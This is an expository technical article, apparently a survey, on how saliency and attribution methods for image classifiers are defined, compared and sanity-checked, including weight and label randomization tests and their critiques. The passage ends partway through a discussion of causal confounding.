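# How saliency methods for image classifiers are tested, compared and ranked

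## Saliency maps, the datasets and the missing ground truth

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes in a picture as an array of numbers and returns a score, called a class score or logit, for each category it has learned to recognise. A classifier for handwritten digits returns ten scores, and its answer is the digit with the highest one. Many classifiers then apply the softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, to turn the scores into probabilities.

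A saliency map, or attribution map, is an array the size of the image (or stretched to that size) that scores each pixel for its importance to one of the classifier's outputs. A saliency method takes a classifier and an image and returns such a map. People usually view the map as a heatmap and use it to guess why a network made a mistake, or to show a doctor which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. Dozens of methods exist, and they often produce conflicting maps. Nobody has the correct map for an ordinary trained network, so researchers test the methods indirectly, and much of the dispute in the field is about what those tests prove.

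A saliency map explains one particular output of a classifier. For a photograph of a cat beside a dog, the map for "cat" should differ from the map for "dog". The map also depends on whether it explains a class's raw score or its probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used raw scores to generate images typical of a class, because an optimiser can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of other classes. Similarly, a pixel may matter to the probability of "ship" only because it lowers the score for "truck". *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on saliency methods, allows either quantity, so two maps of the same image can differ simply because one explains the score and the other the probability.

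### The methods

In what follows, S(x) is the score of the chosen class and xᵢ is the value of pixel i.

**Gradient.** The score for each pixel is the slope of the class score with respect to that pixel:

∂S/∂xᵢ

Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The size of a weight is then a natural measure of the pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the network's slopes at that image. Each pixel in a colour image has three values and therefore three slopes, and they kept the slope with the largest absolute value.

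**Gradient × input.** This method multiplies the slope by the pixel's own value:

xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) presents the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. For a linear classifier, the product is exactly the pixel's contribution to the output. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that multiplying by the input means a pixel with value 0 can never show up on the map. If 0 encodes black, the map for a black ball on a white background will leave out the ball.

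**Integrated gradients.** Both methods so far use the slope at the image itself, and a slope can be flat there even though the pixel did a great deal to raise the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. As x goes from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1, but all of the rise happens before x = 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, and so is gradient × input. Their remedy is to choose a baseline image x′, often plain black, and average the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the image:

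(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 over half of the path and 0 over the rest, so the average is ½. Multiplied by the distance of 2, this gives x a score of 1, which equals the full rise in S. In general, the pixel scores add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum, which Sundararajan and colleagues say takes between 20 and 300 calls to the network.

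**SmoothGrad.** Raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues found that a pixel's slope can swing sharply between two images that no person could tell apart and that the network classifies correctly throughout. They therefore add random noise to the image, compute a map M for each noisy copy, and average:

(1/n) · Σₖ M(x + gₖ), where each gₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

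SmoothGrad averages the saliency maps of many noisy copies of an image. Smilkov et al. preferred the results with noise at 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. The maps being averaged are usually gradients, but the averaging works with any gradient-based method.

**Guided backpropagation.** A computer finds the gradient by passing a signal backwards through the network, layer by layer. At each ReLU unit the ordinary gradient lets the signal r through if the unit's input z was positive on the forward pass, and blocks it otherwise. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added another condition:

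pass r if z > 0 and r > 0; otherwise pass 0

The maps are much crisper, but Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they are no longer gradients of anything. The method also cannot identify negative influence on the output, which *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts as a clear drawback.

**Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. That layer holds a stack of small grids, called feature maps, which still keep track of where things are in the picture. Call the k-th grid Aᵏ and its number of cells Z. The method gives each grid a weight equal to its average slope, adds up the weighted grids and discards negative totals:

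wₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, and then map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

Grad-CAM drops the negative values because those places are expected to belong to other classes. The resulting map is coarse. In the networks used in the paper, it is 14 × 14 and has to be stretched to the size of the image, so each cell covers a block 16 pixels wide in a 224 × 224 image. Multiplying the stretched map by the guided backpropagation map gives a sharper hybrid, Guided Grad-CAM.

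Five more methods recur in the comparisons. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score backwards through the network, dividing it among the units in proportion to what each contributed on the forward pass. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that a common version of LRP reduces to gradient × input when all the network's nonlinearities are ReLUs. Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus used in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covers part of the image with a patch and records how far the score falls. The patch size affects the map considerably. LIME switches regions of the image on and off at random and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. SHAP approximates the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a pixel's effect over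 every possible order of adding the pixels. RISE runs the network on many randomly masked copies of the image and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the score high.

### Two pixels, two answers

Saliency methods can disagree even when the image has only two pixels. Let the class score be f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂, where a pixel value of 0 is black and 1 is white, and let the image be x = (0.2, 0.9), a dark pixel beside a bright one. The score is 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5.

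| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Larger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 | Pixel 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 1 | Pixel 1 |
| Gradient × input | 0.6 | 0.9 | Pixel 2 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.6 | 0.9 | Pixel 2 |

All four are correct. The function is linear, so noise and saturation don't interfere, and the classifier's workings are fully known. The gradient shows which pixel would affect the score most if changed slightly. Gradient × input and integrated gradients show how much each pixel contributes to the 1.5, compared with a black image. Ancona and colleagues call attributions like the gradient local and the others global. In their example, two investments grow by factors of 1.05 and 10 over ten years. These factors are the local attributions, but the money each investment brings in also depends on the amount invested.

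Changing the baseline also changes the question. With a white baseline, (1, 1), integrated gradients gives −2.4 to pixel 1 and −0.1 to pixel 2, so the darkness of pixel 1 accounts for most of the drop in the classifier's score relative to white. Pixel 1 now ranks first by absolute value but last if the signs are kept. When a test ranks the gradient above integrated gradients, or the reverse, the result may therefore reflect only which of these questions the test was built around.

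### MNIST and STL-10

The recurring examples come from two image datasets, MNIST and STL-10. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits on a black background. Each image is 28 × 28, which gives 784 pixels with one value each. STL-10 contains colour photographs. According to *IMPACTX* (Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues, 2025), each is 96 × 96 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes: airplane, bird, car, cat, deer, dog, horse, monkey, ship and truck. Each photograph therefore has 9,216 pixels with three values each. The dataset has 5,000 labelled images for training and 8,000 for testing.

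For testing saliency methods, the most important difference between datasets is what surrounds the object. MNIST digits have an empty background, so the digit is nearly all there is to highlight, and a map in the shape of a 3 looks right almost regardless of what produced it. Gradient × input and integrated gradients with a black baseline can hardly avoid producing such a map. Where the background has the value 0, gradient × input is 0 because it multiplies by the pixel value, and integrated gradients is 0 because the pixel equals the baseline. The outline of the digit therefore appears in the map even if the network has learned nothing. Preprocessing that gives black a nonzero value, such as subtracting the average image, removes this effect for gradient × input. A map can still be wrong on MNIST, because empty space can also be evidence. The gap on the left side of a 3 helps distinguish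 it from an 8, but a method that multiplies by a pixel value of 0 cannot highlight that gap.

STL-10 photographs include sky, grass, road or water, and a classifier can learn from all of these. Ships are mostly on water, so a network might recognise a ship by the water and hardly use the hull. Wang and colleagues cite a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Sundararajan and colleagues saw a milder case in their own maps, which gave high scores to both a cabbage butterfly and the leaf under it. A map that highlights areas outside the object might well be correct for such images.

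The sign of a score also means different things in MNIST and in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Digits in MNIST are always white, so a positive gradient means that more brightness at that pixel would favour the class. A ball in a photograph can be light on dark or dark on light, and the sign of the gradient flips between the two. Smilkov and colleagues found that taking absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet, and suggested this as a possible reason. Absolute values are reasonable for a picture, but they discard the sign, so anyone who compares maps numerically has to decide whether to use them.

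### Bad method or strange classifier

Suppose that a saliency map for a photograph of a ship highlights the water. The classifier may rely on the water, in which case the map is accurate and has exposed a serious flaw in the network. Or the classifier may rely on the hull, and the method may highlight the waves only because it favours busy texture. The map alone can't show which explanation is right. A map that highlights the ship is also inconclusive, because *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that an edge detector, which involves no classifier, produces images strikingly similar to those from some saliency methods. The speckle in gradient maps is ambiguous in the same way. Smilkov and colleagues, who invented a way to remove it, conceded that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision.

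Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted experiments because every empirical test they could think of failed to separate faults in the method from faults in the model. Tests that alter the image add another problem, since the score may fall only because the altered image is unlike anything in the network's training data. They turned instead to axioms, properties that any decent method should have, such as completeness, or giving identical maps for two networks that compute the same function in different ways.

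Axioms rule out some methods, but a single axiom can leave many possible scores. Wang and colleagues observe that requiring the scores to add up to the output gives only one equation, with as many unknowns as there are pixels. In the two-pixel example, (0.6, 0.9) satisfies it, and so do (1.5, 0) and (−5, 6.5). Further axioms rule out more candidates, and Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its family to treat interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer repaired versions. Even a correct proof doesn't settle which axioms to choose. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3), with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives all the credit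 to x₁, because x₁ determines the minimum, while the Shapley value gives each input one half. Both sets of scores add up to the output of 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one to the other seems "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, conclude more generally that no method is free of assumptions.

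Researchers test saliency methods by scrambling a network's weights to see whether the saliency map changes, deleting the high-scoring pixels to see whether the class score falls, or designing datasets in which they know beforehand which pixels matter.

### What a good map might mean

A saliency map's faithfulness, plausibility and stability are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the classifier's output depends on. Plausibility is how well it matches what a person would consider important in the image. Stability is how little the map changes when the image changes slightly and the output does not.

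If the classifier recognises ships by the water, a map that highlights the ship is plausible but unfaithful. Much of the early evidence for saliency methods nonetheless concerned plausibility. Smilkov and colleagues judged maps by eye, asking whether the highlights fell on the object and whether they moved when the class changed. Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes around the hot regions of their maps and compared them with the true positions of objects in ImageNet photographs. The single-guess error was 56.5 per cent for Grad-CAM, against 61.1 per cent for the gradient on the same network. This result is useful to anyone who wants to find objects, but it is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that the network used the object and ignored its surroundings, which is part of what the map was meant to reveal.

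A saliency map can be faithful without being stable, although Nielsen and colleagues list stability as a property every method should have. The gradients of a real network change sharply between images that look identical, so a map that reports them accurately changes sharply too. Smoothing makes the map steadier by measuring something slightly different, the average gradient in a neighbourhood of the image.

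The evidence needed from a test also depends on how the result will be used. One failure is enough to reject a method, provided that it concerns something the task requires. Adebayo and colleagues argue that a method is unsuitable for a task if its maps stay the same under a change that ought to matter for that task. Ranking methods requires more evidence, because each method needs a score and there must be some reason to believe that a higher score means a more faithful map. To compare classifiers, a researcher applies one method to several networks and attributes differences between the maps to differences between the networks. This assumes that the method responds to the network. Selvaraju and colleagues ran a similar comparison with people, and reported that Guided Grad-CAM helped untrained users pick out the stronger of two networks that made identical predictions.

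### How alike are two maps?

Nearly all of these tests compare two maps to see how similar they are, usually with one of two measures.

Rank correlation, in Spearman's version, ignores the scores themselves and compares only the order in which the maps put the pixels. Rank the n pixels in each map and let dᵢ be the difference between pixel i's two ranks. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

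The rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. In the two-pixel example, the gradient and gradient × input have a rank correlation of −1. Methods agree more than that on real tasks, but not strongly. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median correlation between maps of the same prediction was below 0.5.

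Adebayo and colleagues compute rank correlation on both signed scores and absolute values, and the choice between them can decide the outcome. The scores (3, −2, 1) and (−3, 2, −1) have a correlation of −1 with signs and 1 without. Blank backgrounds make the gap worse. For example, two maps of an MNIST digit might score exactly 0 on the background, which is four fifths of the pixels, and have random, unrelated scores on the digit, half of them negative. With signs, their expected correlation is about 0. On absolute values it is about 0.98, because in both maps the background pixels tie for the lowest rank and the digit pixels rank above them, even though the maps share only the shape of the digit.

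The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares maps patch by patch, which brings it closer to what the eye does. For a patch u of one map and the matching patch v of the other,

SSIM(u, v) = (2μᵤμᵥ + C₁)(2σᵤᵥ + C₂) / [(μᵤ² + μᵥ² + C₁)(σᵤ² + σᵥ² + C₂)]

where μ is the mean of a patch, σ² its variance and σᵤᵥ the covariance of the two patches. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fraction from blowing up when the patches are nearly flat. The index for the whole map is the average over all patches, and it reaches 1 only if the maps are identical. Unlike rank correlation it depends on the size of the scores, so researchers rescale the maps to a common range beforehand. It shares the weakness for empty space, however. Two patches that are zero throughout leave C₁C₂ over C₁C₂, a perfect 1, and on an MNIST image there can be many such patches.

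## Does the map depend on the trained model? Randomization tests

An edge detector can trace the outline of a ship without a classifier, so a map that looks right may contain no information about the network it is supposed to explain. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for this problem. The parameter randomization test replaces the network's learned weights with random values. The label randomization test trains a second network on shuffled labels. In both, they compare the new map of an image with the original.

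The argument behind the parameter test runs as follows:

1. Someone who debugs a network needs to know how it arrives at its outputs, which depends on the weights it learned in training.
2. A saliency map can help with this only if the map depends on those weights.
3. A certain method returns nearly the same map after random values have replaced the weights.

Therefore, that method's maps are unfit for debugging. The label test uses the same argument, but applies it to the relationship between images and labels instead of the weights.

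The conclusion applies only to tasks for which premise 2 holds. Even with random weights, a network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections) affects how it processes an image. Adebayo and colleagues cite work in which randomly initialised networks, trained only on a single image, could remove noise from it. A method that ignores the weights might therefore still provide information about the architecture, but Adebayo and colleagues would use it only where knowing the architecture is enough.

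### Replacing the weights

A linear classifier shows the expected effect. In the two-pixel example, f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂, the gradient map is (3, 1). If random weights change the function to −x₁ + 2x₂, the gradient map becomes (−1, 2), and the second pixel now ranks above the first.

For a deep network, the main version of the test is cascading randomization:

1. Compute the saliency map of an image with the trained network.
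2. Give the top layer, which produces the class scores, new random weights, and compute the map again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. After each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

Randomizing the top layer makes the class scores meaningless, so the map should change at this first step. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues randomize one layer at a time, keeping the learned weights in all the others. This separates the map's dependence on the upper layers from its dependence on the lower ones.

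They used three networks. The first, Inception v3, is a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Its five highest-scoring classes include the correct one for 93.9 per cent of test images. They randomized it in 17 stages. The second is a small convolutional network with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. The third is a multilayer perceptron, which has no convolutions and connects every unit to every unit in the next layer. Its hidden layers have 2,500 and 1,500 units. They trained the two small networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format but shows clothing instead of digits. The findings were the same whether they drew the random weights from a normal or a uniform distribution.

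The randomization tests compared maps using rank correlation, with and without absolute values. On ImageNet, they also used SSIM and a measure called HOG, which compares the directions of edges in the two maps. Comparing the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with pure noise gave values within 0.002 of zero on all four measures.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights did. But the evidence for Grad-CAM is mixed, since its SSIM on Inception v3 stayed high, close to that of the methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, and SSIM counts two empty patches as a perfect match.

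Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Adebayo and colleagues reported that the maps from both methods didn't change on any architecture or dataset, however many layers they randomized. This was an overstatement caused by a bug in the code. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that the bug kept both methods' maps identical when the early layers were randomized. Without the bug, guided backpropagation still gave the same map after they randomized the last layer. It therefore still fails for the part of the network that produces the answer, where failure is most damaging.

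For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the map values. In a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible in the maps after several stages of randomization. SSIM, HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values all reflected this resemblance to the original map. With signs kept, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. On Inception v3, the signed curves for integrated gradients, gradient × input and the plain gradient coincided. Someone who views the maps in absolute value will therefore see hardly any difference between a trained network and a randomized one, even though the signed maps differ greatly.

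A map can change without being informative. Binder (2022) objects that maps of random noise easily score high when randomization starts from the top layer.

### Shuffling the labels

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly permuted the labels of the training images, so in MNIST one handwritten 3 might be labelled 7 and another 0. They trained a network on these labels until its predictions matched more than 95 per cent of them. It could do this only by memorising individual images, because a digit's shape no longer predicted its label. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. The researchers then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images for both.

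Unlike a network with random weights, the network in the label test has learned to tell thousands of training images apart, possibly by their strokes and edges. But it hasn't learned which features make a digit a 3. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of medical scans. If the map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly reassigned diagnoses, the map explained nothing about how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

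The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's broke up into more disconnected regions. Guided backpropagation produced visibly different maps this time, but on a test image of a 0 it still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so the map looked plausible. With gradient × input and integrated gradients, many signs changed but the digit remained easy to recognise. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations, even though the network had learned nothing about digits. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the tasks used in such tests introduce confounding.

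### Why multiplying by the image preserves the digit

For example, a row of six pixels might cross a stroke of an MNIST digit, with values of 0 in the background, 0.5 at the stroke's edge and 1 in its middle. We can multiply this row by each of two unrelated gradients, u and v, as if they came from two networks with different random weights.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
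|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image x | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient u | 1.2 | −0.7 | 0.5 | −1.4 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Gradient v | 0.4 | −1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −1.3 | 0.2 |
| x · u | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| x · v | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.65 | 0 |

The two gradients are only weakly related, with a rank correlation of −0.14 on signed values and 0.14 on absolute values. After multiplication by the image, the correlation is −0.03 on signed values but 0.81 on absolute values. Both products are zero outside the stroke and nonzero on it, so both show the shape of the stroke.

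A background of exactly zero makes the effect extreme, but the effect doesn't depend on it. If the random gradient has the same distribution at every pixel, then on average

E|xᵢuᵢ| = |xᵢ| · E|uᵢ|

and the size of the product follows the size of the pixel value. In an STL-10 photograph of a dark ship under a bright sky, with black encoded as 0, the sky would dominate the map and the ship would appear as a dark shape against it. Adebayo and colleagues tried this on ImageNet photographs. They multiplied each photograph by two random vectors and measured how similar the products were. The image dominated, even when the vectors changed drastically.

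Integrated gradients behaves the same way because it also multiplies, in this case by the difference between the image and the baseline. For a linear classifier with weights w, the slope is w all along the path, so the map is exactly

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · wᵢ

Adebayo and colleagues print an extra factor of one half in this formula. The standard definition doesn't include it, and with it the scores would add up to only half of S(x) − S(x′). The factor doesn't affect their point that random weights turn the gradient map into white noise but turn integrated gradients into a noisy copy of the image. In the two-pixel example, gradient × input gives (0.6, 0.9) under the original weights and (−0.2, 1.8) under the random ones, so the bright pixel, pixel 2, ranks first both times.

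Each map correctly shows the contributions for its network relative to black, so the resemblance between the maps isn't an arithmetic error. The maps are a poor guide to what each network learned because much of what a viewer sees in them comes from the image.

### How a random filter finds edges

Multiplication by the image can't explain everything, since guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by it. Among the methods Adebayo and colleagues compared with an edge detector, guided backpropagation and its variants produced the output most similar to the detector's. When the researchers set everything in a photograph except the edges to zero, the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much the same.

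They traced part of the resemblance to convolution itself, using a network small enough to work out by hand. It slides one 3 × 3 filter w over a greyscale image x, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

l(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU(zᵢⱼ), where zᵢⱼ = Σₖₘ wₖₘ · xᵢ₋ₖ,ⱼ₋ₘ and k and m run from −1 to 1

Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if zᵢⱼ is positive, so that the unit at that position is active, and 0 otherwise. The pixel xᵢⱼ affects only the nine units whose windows include it. Each active unit contributes one filter weight to the slope, and each inactive unit contributes nothing:

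∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₘ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ · wₖₘ

The gradient at a pixel therefore depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In a region of uniform brightness, all nine receive the same input, so either all are active or none are. The gradient is then either the sum of the filter weights or zero throughout the region. At an edge, only some units are active, so the gradient has a different value.

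The same thing happens in one dimension, for example when the filter is (2, −3, 2) and the image is a longer row of pixels that goes from dark to bright between pixels 4 and 5.

| | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 | Pixel 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Unit's input z | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Active? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
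| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 1 |

The filter is untrained, and its gradient is 1 in both the dark and bright regions and differs from 1 only around the edge.

This derivation concerns the plain gradient, which passed the randomization test on deep networks, so it can't fully explain why other methods fail. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that a similar principle might apply to stacked convolutional layers. A realistic layer has many filters, and their edge patterns can cancel out or reinforce one another, depending on how the method combines them.

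### Guided backpropagation redraws the image

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) worked out what happens when a network has many filters. They began with a network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. They drew all the weights independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c.

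Write one patch of the image as a vector y, the i-th filter as wᵢ, and the weight from that filter's unit to the class score as Vᵢ. The unit is active if wᵢ · y is positive. The gradient and guided backpropagation then send the following signals back to the patch:

gradient: Σᵢ Vᵢ · wᵢ, over the active units

guided backpropagation: Σᵢ max(Vᵢ, 0) · wᵢ, over the active units

All the active filters point to some extent in the direction of y, since otherwise wᵢ · y would not be positive. They also lean away from y in random directions, but these parts cancel out on average, so the average active filter is a multiple of the patch. Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters with weights that are never negative. With N filters, the expected result is

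N · (c² / 2π) · y / ‖y‖

where ‖y‖ is the length of the vector y. This is the patch itself, rescaled. Putting the patches back together gives approximately the original image, provided that they have similar lengths, and the chosen class plays no role. The gradient uses Vᵢ with its sign. Positive and negative weights are equally likely, so the copies of the patch cancel and leave noise.

This explains why guided backpropagation gives such crisp pictures with random weights. It also predicts that the effect should disappear when a network has too few filters for its patch size. The number of filters needed for a good copy grows with p/ε², where p is the number of values in a patch and ε is the acceptable error. A 3 × 3 colour patch has 27 values, so an error of 0.1 takes at most a few thousand filters. In a fully connected network the patch is the whole image, so for a 224 × 224 colour image,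 which has 150,528 values, the same formula gives about 15 million units. In the experiments, guided backpropagation returned only noise for a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. Even with 70,000 hidden units and images reduced to 64 × 64, the result was worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters.

The theory is a weaker fit for the multilayer perceptron in Adebayo and colleagues' test. That network has no small patches, yet they reported that its guided backpropagation maps didn't change either. The bug in their code may partly explain this result.

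Nie and colleagues also analysed DeconvNet, an older method that blocks negative signals on the backward pass but ignores whether a unit was active on the forward pass. Without the restriction to active units, the filters average out to zero and the map is noise. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, largely restores the restriction, because the largest value usually comes from an active unit. Adding a max-pooling layer to the random network turned DeconvNet's noise into a recognisable picture. Greater depth made little difference. On VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, with random weights throughout, both methods reproduced the fine detail of a photograph of a cat, while the gradient remained noise.

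Training changes the guided backpropagation map only partly. Trained filters respond to particular patterns, mostly edges in the first layer. Patches without such patterns activate few units and drop out of the map. Nie and colleagues therefore describe guided backpropagation on a trained network as partial image recovery. A plain edge detector marks every sharp change in brightness, whereas guided backpropagation filters out some of the background. This filtering depends on the learned weights but hardly on the class.

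They supported this with three experiments on VGG-16. In one, they computed maps for two randomly chosen classes for each of 10,000 ImageNet images and measured the distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. In another, they made a tiny change to a photograph of a panda that made the network classify it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two stayed almost the same.

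The third experiment was close to a randomization test. When the convolutional layers were trained but the fully connected layers above them had random weights, guided backpropagation gave almost the same map as on the fully trained network. Randomizing only the first convolutional layer blurred the map. Randomizing a middle layer left it sharp but made the background reappear, and randomizing a late one had little visible effect. Guided backpropagation therefore depends on the trained weights, but mainly in the early layers, which fits the correction by Sixt and colleagues. Its maps might show which parts of an image pass through the early filters, but not why the network classified the image as a panda.

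### Rules that lose the last layers

Guided backpropagation is one of several methods that change the rule for passing signals backwards. Others have the same defect for a different reason. Some versions of LRP count only positive contributions when they divide the class score among the units below, a choice known as the z⁺-rule. If hᵢ is the activity of lower unit i and wᵢⱼ is its weight to upper unit j, the lower unit receives this share of the upper unit's relevance:

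max(wᵢⱼhᵢ, 0) / Σₖ max(wₖⱼhₖ, 0)

The shares for one layer form a matrix Z with no negative entries, and the final map is the product of these matrices applied to the starting signal v:

map = Z₁Z₂…Zₙ · v

Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of nonnegative matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The starting signal, which specifies the class, can then affect only the map's overall size and sign.

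Suppose that each layer has two units, and each unit passes three quarters of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one quarter to the other. The relevance for "cat" starts entirely on the left, (1, 0), and the relevance for "dog" starts entirely on the right, (0, 1). One layer down, the values are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). After five layers they are about (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52), and after ten they differ by less than 0.001. Each layer takes a weighted average of the two values above it, which shrinks the difference between the classes.

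The ordinary gradient avoids this because its matrices contain negative entries. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) turns every vector by 45 degrees, so the signals for "cat" and "dog", which start at right angles, stay that way through any number of such layers.

In real networks, convolution slows the convergence because each unit exchanges relevance only with its neighbours. To measure this convergence, Sixt and colleagues replaced the signal at an upper layer with two random vectors, passed both down through the network and computed their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They used 200 validation images and tested VGG-16 and the deeper ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Most of the modified rules reached a similarity of at least 0.99. Under the z⁺-rule,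 the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

Two of the rules they tested did not converge: the version of LRP equivalent to gradient × input, and DeepLIFT, which distributes the difference between the class scores for the image and a reference image. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each influence the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed only this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. This is good evidence that losing negative contributions causes the convergence.

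The proof doesn't cover every method that failed. Guided backpropagation applies a ReLU during the backward pass, so a simple product of matrices doesn't describe it, and Sixt and colleagues rely on Nie and colleagues' analysis for that method. Sixt and colleagues could show convergence for PatternAttribution only by experiment, with a single set of parameters.

Sixt and colleagues then compared the map for an image's true class with the map for a class chosen at random. The SSIM was close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. In a photograph containing both a cat and a dog, the z⁺-rule produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Cascading randomization divided the methods in the same way. Randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a whole map, as a rank-1 matrix would allow, so they compared the original map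 with both the new map and its negative and kept the higher similarity.

Some repairs improve a method's result on the test without removing the problem. A popular variant of LRP uses the rule equivalent to gradient × input in the final fully connected layers and converging rules in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, its maps changed when the weights were random, but the fully connected layers could only make whole regions stronger or weaker, not change the details within them. On ResNet-50, the variant still converged.

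Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet images usually contain one labelled kind of object, so nobody needed the maps for two classes to differ. They also say that some applications may not need the later layers. For example, Alzheimer's disease affects the whole brain and can be predicted from small local features in brain scans, so a map of those features may still be useful.

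## What passing or failing a randomization test shows

If a saliency map looks the same after researchers scramble a network's weights, this shows that the method ignores the network only if three assumptions hold: a correct map would have changed, the similarity measure picks up the right kind of change, and taking absolute values doesn't hide that change. Researchers have found cases where each of these assumptions fails. Critics such as Yona and Greenfeld still accept the idea behind the test, that a map has to depend on the network it explains. So do Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*.

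### When both networks should highlight the digit

An MNIST image contains little besides the digit, so a network with random weights may respond to the strokes just as a trained one does. The correct maps for the two networks would then look alike, and even a perfect saliency method would fail the test. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that ImageNet has a milder form of this problem, because its photographs usually show a single object near the centre.

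They express the objection as a causal graph with four variables. T is the task, meaning a distribution of images and their labels. X is the image, M is the choice between a trained and a random network, and S is the saliency map. The arrows are

T → M → S and T → X → S

The task affects M because it supplies the training data, and it affects X because it supplies the test images. The test is supposed to measure the effect of M on S. However, a roundabout route, M ← T → X → S, also links the two. Statisticians call this a back-door path, and they close it by holding T fixed and then averaging over its values:

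Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

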